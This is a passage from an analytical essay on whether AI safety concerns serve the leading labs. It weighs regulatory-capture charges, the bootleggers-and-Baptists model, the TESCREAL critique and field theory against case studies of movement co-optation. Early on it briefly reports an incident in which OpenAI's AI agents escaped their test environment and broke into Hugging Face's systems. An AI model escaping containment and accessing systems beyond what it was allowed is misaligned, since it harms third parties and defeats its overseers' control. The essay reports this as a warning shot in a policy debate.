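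The founders never had the power to bring about the international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and in 2010 hardly any government would have discussed one. Legg and Hassabis could have declined to found DeepMind, but even Yudkowsky helped connect Hassabis with Thiel, so he did not treat that as the obvious choice at the time.

Coxon hopes American labs will agree with one another to slow down. He thinks such agreements became more viable after "warning shots" such as the August 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the same reasoning, agreements would have been harder to reach in 2015 or 2021. The American government would also oppose an agreement to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned that "we can't pause" because China would not.

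In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not been complaining mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. Soares asks for a direct answer, which Amodei could have given without any rival's agreement.

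## The case that safety concerns serve the dominant companies

Ellen, Coxon and Soares all fear advanced AI and want the labs to act on that fear. Other critics doubt that AI safety ever challenged the industry. They include an adviser to President Trump who wants few rules for AI and scholars of AI ethics who want strict ones. They make three claims, which need different evidence:

- Talk of catastrophe benefits the leading labs.
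- The labs took up such talk because it benefits them.
- A single worldview produces both the fear of AGI and the wish to build it.

Someone could accept that the labs benefit from safety concerns and reject the other claims. The claim about a shared worldview also fits badly with the claim about motive, since founders who believed that AGI could end the world did not need a commercial reason to say so.

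### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

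Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In Sacks's version, a large company frightens legislators into passing rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. This could work because some compliance costs, such as audits and reports, don't grow much with the size of the firm. If these costs were, for illustration, $20 million a year, they would equal 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at about $68 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million.

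Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the charge and that Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first donors, defended Anthropic.

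A year later Sacks made a more precise objection. Anthropic had drafted a safety bill that would treat a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller firms. Legislators can check this objection and fix the problem without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere.

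Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. He told the labs to slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability is a weak deterrent against the disasters that the safety movement fears most, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Sacks thinks those fears are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

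Some people who want regulation share part of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would stand even if everyone at Anthropic were entirely honest.

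### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a model in 1983 that helps separate benefit from motive. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of rules that cost them money.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle explains this with the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers spend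 some of their expected profits to get the law passed.

One of his examples is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the bird closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and the company's profit for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million. Environmentalists had campaigned to protect the owl, and Weyerhaeuser's windfall is no evidence that they secretly meant to help the company.

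The same reasoning applies to somebody who is both kind of supporter at once. If a Baptist inherited an illegal still, he would start to profit from a law he had always favoured, and the profit would reveal nothing about why he favoured it. A lab's support for a rule is evidence of a cynical motive only if a cynical lab would be more likely than a sincere one to support it:

odds of cynicism after = odds before × P(support if cynical) / P(support if sincere)

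Suppose a rule would both reduce the risk from AI and burden start-ups. If a cynical lab and a sincere one would each support it with a probability of 0.8, an observer learns nothing about a lab's sincerity from its support. Now suppose a second rule would burden only the lab itself, and a cynical lab would support it with a probability of 0.1 and a sincere one with a probability of 0.5. Support for this rule would cut the odds that the lab is cynical to a fifth of what they were. Sacks invests in start-ups, which stand to gain from lighter regulation, but by the same reasoning, his interest does not show that his argument is insincere.

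Yandle thought the details of a rule were the best guide to who expected to profit. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they wanted less competition but still needed people to drink. In 1977 Congress delighted producers of dirty coal by requiring every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Yandle also treated rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones as a clue that bootleggers are involved. The equivalent in AI would be a law that was stricter for newcomers than for models already on sale.

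In the bootleggers-and-Baptists model, the Baptists may be right that drinking does great harm, even if bootleggers profit from the Sunday laws. In the same way, AI may be very dangerous even if Anthropic profits from being the company that warns about it.

### One worldview behind the fear and the ambition

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think profit doesn't fully explain the labs. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they trace the bundle to transhumanism, and transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists. They also argue that the movements share members, rich backers and an inherited obsession with IQ.

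The part of their argument most relevant to the labs is about utopia and apocalypse, which they call "two sides of the same coin". People in these movements tend to believe that superintelligence would be the most important event in history. They think it could end disease and death and take humanity to the stars if its values were right, but would by default kill everyone if they were wrong. Anyone who believes this has reason both to dread AGI and to want to build it properly. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that even the most extreme "doomers" want AGI and merely think humanity isn't ready for it. Torres thinks the profit motive explains what oil companies do, but at most half of what AI companies do.

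Torres gives some of the evidence in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Yudkowsky started a mailing list in 2001 whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, contributed to it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly teasing, but his remark is consistent with the other evidence. Torres compares people who helped start the AI race and now offer to manage it to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain.

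This account fits Legg very well. It fits Hassabis less well, given his ambitions as a student and, according to Mallaby, his distance from the Singularity crowd. Torres, however, says Hassabis was involved with the movement for a long time. Torres accepts that many employees of the labs reject the worldview or have hardly heard of it.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan calls the seven movements loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. The label does help explain why a small group of people took AGI seriously long before most researchers did. It is much less useful for predicting what they would do about it, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the largest AI computing centres, and Altman, who builds them. The link to eugenics also cannot show whether AI is dangerous, because people whose ideas have an ugly history can still be right about a technical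 risk.

Apart from this history, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not be used for. On this view, trying to build AGI is unsafe from the start, and calling a company that does so a safety company helps it avoid responsibility for the harm its products already do. Anthropic would answer that it tests its models extensively, but Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, and none of the three labs has accepted that limit.

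### Who defines safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety movement maintains itself. They described it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examined it at four sites:

- Web forums and career advice, where newcomers learn the community's ideas and look for work that fits them
- Forecasting of how AI will develop
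- Research papers on AI safety
- Prize competitions

They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. In their opening illustration, a computer science student joins a discussion group, reads about the danger on forums, and chooses a career to reduce it. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and keeps reading the forums' safety papers after work. According to the abstract at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, members have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures that they keep influencing the debate about AI.

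Ahmed told Hendrix that the researchers began the project in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was pouring money into the community. They wondered whether the community would still exist a year later, but by 2024 it was larger than ever. Ahmed described forum users who advised one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimated that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field, which could lead readers to mistake their views for a consensus.

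Most research fields have forums, careers and prizes, so the four sites alone do not show that the community's beliefs are wrong or that companies control it. The study matters here because the community's members work in labs, universities and think tanks. A legislator who hears the same warning from all three may count three independent opinions when the speakers all learned it in the same place.

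*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, measures how much research is now about this kind of safety. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. But Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on highly capable systems, so their definitions guaranteed some of that gap. The growth figures are stronger evidence, although they don't show that safety grew at the expense of ethics.

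Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to what has happened to the word itself. Engineers who work on reactors or aircraft use "safety" to mean that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. One early proposal for nuclear power set the upper limit at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Its author, the engineer Chauncey Starr, thought that in a democracy the experts should measure the risk and leave others to decide how much was tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies now do both jobs. They call this "safety revisionism" and give examples of terms that have changed meaning:

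| Term | In safety or security engineering | In AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings | Aligning a model with human intentions, or limiting the spread of its capabilities |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a risk limit somebody has already set | At DeepMind, a basis for setting the target itself |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

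Older safety terms still sound reassuring, so a military official who hears that a model has a safety case may assume it has passed the kind of test a weapon has to pass. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies also use talk of existential risk and a race with China to justify adopting AI quickly and holding it to lower standards than other military technology.

This is the best-documented example of how safety language can help the labs, because anyone can compare the companies' definitions with the engineers'. It is not evidence of a plan, and Khlaaf and Myers West allow that the weakening of standards may be inadvertent. Wang (2024) suggests a possible reason in *Contesting AI Safety*, which calls AI safety a "boundary object", a loosely defined idea that lets groups with different aims cooperate without agreeing on what it means. The labs could reply that traditional engineering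 has no agreed limit for a general-purpose system that might acquire aims of its own. Khlaaf and Myers West would say that such systems should therefore be kept out of weapons and critical infrastructure, and that their makers should not get to choose the limit.

### Whether the fear depends on the companies

The fear is much older than the labs. In a 1960 essay that Wang quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, "the catastrophe" of their dominance came "nearer and nearer". Legg was lecturing on the danger in 2009, before he had a company to promote. Yandle describes the opposite order among American corn growers, who already had an ethanol subsidy and took up global warming as a reason to keep it when Congress threatened to take it away. He called such people bootleggers in "Baptist costumes". The AI founders had the fear before they had profits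 to protect, so it is hard to argue that they invented it for that purpose.

Safety concerns can serve the dominant companies even if the founders and investors are sincere. Some people who feared AI concluded that they should build it carefully, and others that nobody should build it. Investors could make money only by backing the first group. Members of that group now run companies with thousands of employees, and their version of the fear is the one most politicians hear. Gebru, Khlaaf and Sacks do not make this argument, but it is probably the strongest reason to call AI safety an ideology of incumbents, in Fligstein and McAdam's sense of the word.

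The argument that safety concerns serve the dominant companies applies only to the version of those concerns that favours building AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, which would destroy the labs' main business, and many others who fear AI have no stake in a lab. Some of them depend on donors who do, which makes their independence less clear, but an ideology designed to serve the dominant companies would be unlikely to lead so many people to demand that they be shut down.

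The labs have also backed rules that would cost them money, such as the 60- to 90-day wait between models in Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), they find the labs' pleas for limits remarkable because most businesses have fought limits on competition "since the dawn of capitalism". The pleas look less unusual beside Yandle's account of London's weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

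The waiting period could hurt Anthropic if it applied only to the most advanced labs, because less advanced labs could catch up during every pause. A purely self-interested leading lab would oppose such a rule. Applying the waiting period to every lab would help to preserve the existing ranking. A lab also risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass, so the labs' lobbying on the details of a bill that might pass would be better evidence of their motives than any essay.

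## How field theory places actors that are both incumbent and challenger

Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait between AI models is hard for field theory to explain. The fifteenth of Fligstein and McAdam's sixteen propositions about fields is that skilled incumbents defend the status quo. Any new idea of how to organise the field should therefore come from challengers or from invaders, meaning groups that were not in the field before. Yet Amodei runs one of the two largest independent labs and is asking for rules that would change how all the labs compete. Either Anthropic isn't really an incumbent, or the plan protects the existing order more than it seems, or the proposition is wrong.

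Sacks has in effect given the second answer by calling the plan regulatory capture. Another view is that the labs and their safety staff are hybrids, incumbents in one field or respect and challengers in another. The best argument for this view is that it fits people whom simpler accounts don't fit, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has warned that AI might kill everyone. It would be odd for him to hold that job if AI safety were only a challenger to the industry, or to give that warning in public if AI safety were only an ideology that suits the industry.

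The label can also be applied too easily. Almost everyone is subordinate to someone, so a sympathetic observer could describe nearly any powerful company as a challenger in some respect. The label is useful only if it leads to predictions that could prove false.

### Whether incumbents start change

Fligstein and McAdam argue that incumbents have an interest in the existing rules and find it hard to imagine others, because they helped write those rules and have done well under them. In a crisis, incumbents first stick to whatever made them successful. If that fails, they may ask the state to help them preserve the field. Invaders are often the most effective competitors because the field's conventions do not bind them.

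Amodei's appeal to Congress partly fits this description, since he leads a dominant company and wants the state to stabilize the field. But he is also asking for limits on the activity that made his company successful, which Fligstein and McAdam would not expect.

Jack Goldstone and Bert Useem, who had studied revolutions and prison riots, called the fifteenth proposition "plainly false" in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2012). They argued that incumbents start change more often than challengers do. People at the top are often the first to notice an institution's shortage of money or recruits, a threat from a rival, or a new opportunity. Mikhail Gorbachev began to reform the Soviet Union well before any challenger had much effect. Toyota's leaders reshaped labour rules and factory operations to compete with General Motors. In the revolutions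 Goldstone studied, attempts at reform from above always came first and set off the protests from below.

Toyota is the weaker of these examples. Its leaders were incumbents within Toyota but newcomers to the American market that General Motors dominated, so Fligstein and McAdam could count them as invaders. Gorbachev is much harder to describe as a challenger, because he led the ruling party of a one-party state. He lost his office and the state collapsed, so an incumbent who starts a change may not control where it leads.

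Goldstone and Useem's work on prisons suggests that outsiders are likely to get a hearing when people in authority are divided. They found that riots occurred where wardens had stopped cooperating with state officials, or staff with wardens, because prisoners then expected someone in authority to respond. Prisoners' own organisation was not enough to cause a riot. AI companies have little in common with prisons, but campaigners may have a similar opening when people inside the labs disagree openly, as when current employees publicly backed Jacob Coxon.

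Goldstone and Useem also criticized Fligstein and McAdam for leaving out values. In the 2011 article, a group's role depends mainly on its place in the hierarchy. Two labs with the same revenue and computing contracts would have the same role, even if only one lab's founders feared human extinction. Goldstone and Useem think values and identities largely determine how groups treat one another, so they would expect the two labs to behave differently.

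They added that hierarchies work in different ways. Citizens of a democracy can remove their leaders, but employees who object to a company's plans can usually only resign. Safety researchers who lose an argument inside a lab are in the same position as other employees, however much their colleagues respect them.

Fligstein and McAdam replied in the same journal, and Rojas (2012) summarised the exchange in a sociology blog post, *fligstein/mcadam vs. goldstone/useem*. Goldstone and Useem had called the propositions too vague to test, and Fligstein and McAdam simply disagreed. On values, they said their forthcoming book would cover what the article had not. That book, *A Theory of Fields*, puts language, culture and the search for meaning at the centre of human cooperation. But this is a claim about people in general, and it doesn't predict how a company run by people who fear its product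 will differ from its rivals. Rojas thought Fligstein and McAdam had not grasped that elites can themselves bring down a field's order, which is the point that matters most for AI.

The two sides are closer than the word "false" suggests. Fligstein and McAdam offered the fifteenth proposition as a claim about periods of instability. Elsewhere in the article they write that incumbents adjust all the time, by copying challengers, co-opting them or merging with them. They also list three conditions that make a real transformation of a field more likely:

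- An unusually severe shock from outside
- Nearly united opposition from the challengers
- Defection by some of the incumbents or their outside allies

So they do allow for an incumbent that breaks ranks, though they treat it as an exception.

The founders of the AI labs also differ from typical incumbents, whom Fligstein and McAdam expect to lack imagination. Many of these founders feared AI before they had a dominant position to defend, and in that respect they resemble successful invaders. Fligstein and McAdam do not say how long such invaders keep the ideas they arrived with.

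### Ways to place a mixed case

Sociologists have at least four ways to deal with an actor that seems to be both incumbent and challenger. They did not have AI in mind, so applying their ideas to the labs takes some judgement.

The simplest approach is to treat every position as relative to a field. Toyota could then be both an incumbent in Japan and an invader in America. The table applies this to three actors in three fields, counting Anthropic as a field because Fligstein and McAdam treat companies as fields. The outside campaign group in the table is Soares's institute, which wants an international halt.

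| Actor | Frontier AI development | Anthropic as a field | AI safety movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Incumbents | Incumbents | Prominent, with many opponents |
| Anthropic's safety staff | No separate position, because they act through the company | Respected, but dependent on the founders | High standing |
| Soares's institute | Challenger, if the labs take enough notice of it to make it a member | Not a member | Long established, though far poorer than the labs |

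Judging by the founders' row, Anthropic looks less like a hybrid than its leaders might wish. The founders are incumbents in the industry and in their own company, and they are not underdogs in the safety movement either. They can still want to change how the industry runs, as Gorbachev wanted to change the Soviet Union, but that makes them reforming incumbents. The staff are a better example of a hybrid because they have more standing in the movement than power at work.

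Listing people's positions field by field does not predict what they will do when those positions favor different choices. When Amodei decides whether to train a larger model, he has to make a single decision as a member of both the industry and the movement.

Another approach is to look for a dominant coalition instead of a single incumbent. Fligstein and McAdam allow a coalition to include both incumbents and challengers, with some partners stronger than others, and they expect the balance to shift over time. Anthropic began as such a coalition of founders who wanted to build AI, staff who mostly came from the safety community, and investors such as Tallinn who shared their fears. It has since added cloud companies, public shareholders and thousands of employees, so the safety staff are probably a smaller part of the coalition than in 2021. Amodei hopes that trustworthy companies will band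 together until the others adopt their standards, which would create a coalition across the whole industry. Soares's institute would then belong to the opposition, along with anyone else who rejected the coalition's terms.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, from whom Fligstein and McAdam took part of their idea of a field, described artists and intellectuals as a dominated part of the dominant class. Their education and prestige set them above most people, but they have less money and control than business owners. Bourdieu thought this often made them sympathise with people lower in society. He also expected intellectuals and workers to misunderstand each other, because they live in very different conditions even if both resent the same owners.

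This description closely fits the labs' safety staff. They have well-paid jobs and access to models that outsiders cannot study, but their employers decide what to train and when to release it. The July letter about slowing automated AI development suggests that many lab employees sympathise with the labs' critics. The misunderstanding is also present, since most of these employees want to slow the race, while the campaigners want to stop it.

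Among the leaders, Hassabis fits Bourdieu's idea best, because he directs Google's most advanced AI work but depends on Alphabet for his budget. Soares's institute is outside the dominant group, though it may find allies there. The idea is less helpful for predicting whether the staff will act together, because, as Fligstein and McAdam point out, Bourdieu wrote mostly about individuals in fields and said little about how groups organise.

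Gamson's approach is the most exact, because he classified the outcomes of a challenge and not the people who made it. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he examined 53 American protest groups that emerged between 1800 and 1945 and asked two questions about each. Did the group's opponents come to accept it as a legitimate representative of its cause, for example by negotiating with it or giving its members posts? And did the people it spoke for gain the new advantages it had sought? The answers give four outcomes:

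| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5 groups) |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption (6 groups) | Collapse (22 groups) |

A group is co-opted in this sense when it wins acceptance but no new advantages, which can happen even if its members remain sincere. This was the rarest outcome in Gamson's sample, where groups that won acceptance usually won new advantages as well. The presence of safety researchers in the labs is therefore not by itself a reason to assume that the companies have co-opted them.

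The safety staff have clearly won acceptance: they have jobs, budgets and access to models. Whether this is a full response or co-optation depends on whether the labs now build AI differently because of them. Soares's institute has little acceptance from the industry. If governments imposed a halt without giving the institute any role, the outcome would be pre-emption, and if they ignored its demand altogether, it would be collapse.

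Anthropic's founders are harder to classify. They started their own company, so nobody in the industry admitted them, and it is unclear who would have co-opted them. The most likely candidates are the investors, suppliers and customers whose money made the company an incumbent. If those backers accepted the founders as business partners, but the money then determined how the company built AI, the founders would have been co-opted without joining an opponent.

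It is also hard to decide what counts as a new advantage. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is a small gain to someone who wants labs to be a little more cautious, but close to nothing to Soares. Members who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the labs have co-opted the movement, because they wanted different things from it.

### Other movements that entered an industry

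Researchers have studied several movements that worked with an industry or started companies within it. *Activists and Incumbents Structuring Change* (van Wijk, Stam and colleagues, 2013) is about the Dutch campaign for sustainable tourism from 1980 to 2005. The researchers conducted 22 interviews, read the records of companies and their trade association, and mapped the links between 237 people who took leading roles in 233 events, such as conference talks and new projects.

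At first the campaigners worked in two groups that had little contact, one concerned with environmental damage and the other with people in the countries that tourists visited. In 1994 a government advisory council proposed a tax on flights, which alarmed the tour operators. Their trade association, ANVR, became chair of a new forum for companies and campaigners. One interviewee said ANVR wanted "to take the lead and keep the initiative".

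ANVR then designed a scheme that fitted sustainability into the way tour operators already bought flights and hotel rooms. Campaigners who wanted the industry's support learned to propose only what companies considered commercially feasible. For example, they dropped the idea of limiting how many flying holidays a person could take and settled for telling customers about carbon offsets. A prominent radical was sidelined in founding new projects because newcomers the industry found less threatening took over and received the funding.

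But the campaigners also changed ANVR. Years of working with them made ANVR a strong believer in the scheme, and in 2005 it pressed its reluctant members to adopt the scheme too. By 2010 those members held roughly 85 to 90% of the Dutch market for organised holidays. Van Wijk and colleagues call this "mutual cooptation". The industry changed faster once the two sides worked together, but less radically than the campaigners had hoped. The researchers credit the many go-betweens linking the movement to the industry, who made it impossible for any single company to control the movement. ANVR could overrule its members because holidaymakers trusted its label and the companies needed it.

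This was a single case, so nobody can be sure the operators would have done less without the forum. It also differs from AI in who owned the companies. One campaigner became the environmental manager of a leading tour operator, but the campaigners did not run the big firms, so they had to persuade someone else that each measure was affordable. At Anthropic, the same people may propose a safety measure and decide whether the company can afford it. They could adopt bolder measures than an outside owner would accept, but they could also water down their own proposals before anyone else heard of them. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect than the dilution in the Dutch case. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of ANVR, whose label would be one that every lab needs.

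Michael Lounsbury and colleagues found a comparable bargain in American recycling. As van Wijk and colleagues summarise their work, recycling activists began by fighting the waste industry. Later they formed ties with its representatives, negotiated changes in public policy, and promoted for-profit recycling. The activists got more recycling, but in the form the industry favoured. Anthropic's founders have also adopted a profitable version of their cause, in which selling AI pays for making it safe. However, the recycling activists did not own the waste companies, and they never feared that recycling itself might cause a disaster.

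The study with the closest match on ownership is Kim and Schifeling (2022), in *Good Corp, Bad Corp, and the Rise of B Corps*. B Corps are companies that commit themselves in their charters to serving workers, customers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. They must also pass an assessment by a nonprofit called B Lab. Kim and Schifeling wanted to know why such challengers keep appearing after large companies have already responded to earlier ones. They counted the 514 companies that B Lab certified between 2007 and 2011 and compared 272 industries, using two sets of measures:

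- Putting shareholders first, measured by mass layoffs, the gap between executives' and workers' pay, and share buybacks
- Appearing responsible, measured by reputation for social responsibility, trademarks with sustainability terms, and purchases of companies that specialised in sustainability

Both kinds of behaviour encouraged the growth of B Corps. Some founders were reacting to the harm that large companies did, while others wanted to distinguish themselves from large companies that, in their view, only pretended to have reformed. The second finding is more surprising, since one might expect companies to quieten their critics by adopting their language. Something similar may have happened when Anthropic's founders broke away from OpenAI, which had presented itself as the responsible alternative to Google.

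Kim and Schifeling also describe how earlier movements chose whether to let large companies in. Fair-trade campaigners welcomed them, and the companies often took over the cause. Early American microbrewers kept large companies out and risked remaining marginal. The B Corp movement tried to balance growth against purity, and Kim and Schifeling judged that nobody had yet co-opted or marginalised it.

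Like the owners of B Corps, Anthropic's founders wrote a social purpose into their company's legal form. But B Corps had to meet a threshold set by an independent body, and only about 7.5% of the companies that took the B Corp assessment did. The early B Corps were also generally small private businesses, which can refuse to grow if growth would compromise their aims. Anthropic's leaders believe their aims require them to stay at the frontier, so they can't protect their principles by staying small.

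Companies that grow out of social movements usually stay small. Van Wijk and colleagues cite wind power and grass-fed beef, each of which had less than 1% of its industry's sales in the studies they reviewed. These studies cover activists who worked with other people's large companies or owned small ones, but not activists whose own companies came to dominate an industry. They are therefore a weak basis for predicting what Anthropic will do.

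### How radicals can strengthen moderates

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how the appearance of more extreme members helps or hurts a movement's moderates. In the standard positive example, many white Americans considered the NAACP, which fought segregation mainly through the courts, a radical organisation until the mid-1950s. After groups such as the Black Panthers emerged, many white Americans came to think that some change was inevitable and that they should deal with the NAACP and Martin Luther King.

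Truelove and Kellogg (2016), in *The Radical Flank Effect and Cross-occupational Collaboration for Technology Development*, saw the same thing happen inside a company. They spent a year at an American car-sharing firm they call Transco, observing 111 meetings and conducting 126 formal interviews. Engineers had dominated the firm while it invented its technology. Its leaders then decided to concentrate on winning customers, which gave marketing staff more power.

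Both departments had radicals and moderates. The radical marketers wanted to direct the engineers' work, while the moderate ones wanted something closer to a partnership. Among the engineers, the radicals refused to take direction from marketers, and the moderates disliked it but accepted that a public company needed some marketing projects. About three months into the study, Transco announced poor quarterly results, and the radical marketers used them to press their case. Truelove and Kellogg tracked 42 projects that needed an engineer and a marketer to cooperate, and recorded how many the firm launched:

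| Engineers and marketers | First three months | Next nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate engineers, moderate marketers | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Moderate engineers, radical marketers | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Radical engineers, moderate marketers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Radical engineers, radical marketers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 11 |
| All projects | 10 of 20 | 7 of 22 |

The moderate engineers had decided that they could no longer resist all the marketers, so they worked with the moderate ones to avoid something worse. The radical marketers made this possible but got none of their own projects launched. As the last row shows, the share of all projects that reached customers fell from half to about a third, so cooperation across the firm got worse even though the moderates did better. The numbers are small and come from one company, but the difference between the moderates and everyone else is very large.

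Transco is the best comparison for a lab's safety staff, because its incumbents and challengers worked for the same employer and neither group owned it. The main difference is that Transco's leaders had already adopted a strategy that favoured the challengers. Safety staff would need their own leaders to adopt a strategy that favoured them, or some other source of pressure.

When activists founded the company, the founders may be in the position of the moderate engineers, who had power and gave up some of it to avoid losing more. Campaigners who demand a halt could then help Amodei by making a 60- to 90-day wait look modest to investors and politicians. They could equally help staff who want their company to go further than its leaders do. In either case, the campaigners might strengthen people whose plans they reject without advancing their own, as Transco's radicals did.

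*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* also found this effect in experiments, and attributes it to contrast, since moderates look more reasonable beside radicals. The effect might have been stronger if the moderates in these experiments had openly dissociated themselves from the radicals. If opponents persuade the public that the two factions are one, the moderates may gain less support or even lose some. Sacks, who has described the fear of AI as a panic, gives his audience little reason to distinguish between Anthropic and the people who want to shut it down.

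Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined German news coverage of Fridays for Future, a moderate climate movement, before and after a more disruptive group called Last Generation appeared. The trends in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets diverged, but when the researchers compared each kind of outlet with its own earlier coverage and corrected for the number of comparisons, they found no robust effect in news articles. So the presence of radicals doesn't guarantee that moderates will gain.

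### Three tests of a hybrid position

If the labs are both incumbents and challengers, observers should be able to distinguish them from ordinary incumbents by their behavior and by what happens around them.

The first question is whether the founders' aims survive commercial pressure. The most useful cases are those in which keeping a promise would have meant losing money, investors or the lead, because promises that are easy to keep reveal little about those aims. A lab may have good reasons to change a commitment, for example because researchers have learned that it does not reduce risk. In that case, the relevant evidence is whether the lab replaced the commitment with something equally strict, and whether it announced the change before or after it needed the exemption. If a lab drops its commitments whenever they threaten its lead, its position in the field explains its conduct and its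 founders' beliefs add very little. If it keeps some of them despite serious losses, Goldstone and Useem were right to insist that values matter.

The second test is whether the rules of the field change, because a lab could keep every promise and still have no effect on its competitors. Goldstone and Useem distinguish competition under existing rules from attempts to change the rules. If a rival publishes a safety report to attract recruits but still gets ahead by training more capable models sooner, it is competing under the existing rules. A rule that made leading labs slow down, including those that had opposed it, would be stronger evidence of change. If safety researchers hold senior posts in every lab but no such rule ever appears, the result is what Gamson calls co-optation.

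The third test is whether outsiders can oppose the labs without losing too much. People in the safety movement may depend on the labs for jobs or access to models, and on the labs' investors and employees for donations. If so, some of them may keep their objections to themselves, and their silence would be poor evidence that they approve. The Dutch tourism campaign did not need to silence its radicals, because the money went to other people. Observers can check whether the labs' critics keep their funding, access and job prospects, and whether any campaign groups can pay their staff without money from AI. The answer also matters to safety staff inside the labs, who may have less bargaining power if nobody outside can risk asking for more than they do.

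## Whether founding the labs sped up the race

Most critics and defenders of the labs can agree that somebody would have built powerful AI eventually. They disagree about how much later it would have come without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the case for founding a lab depends heavily on the answer.

### How OpenAI scaled up language models

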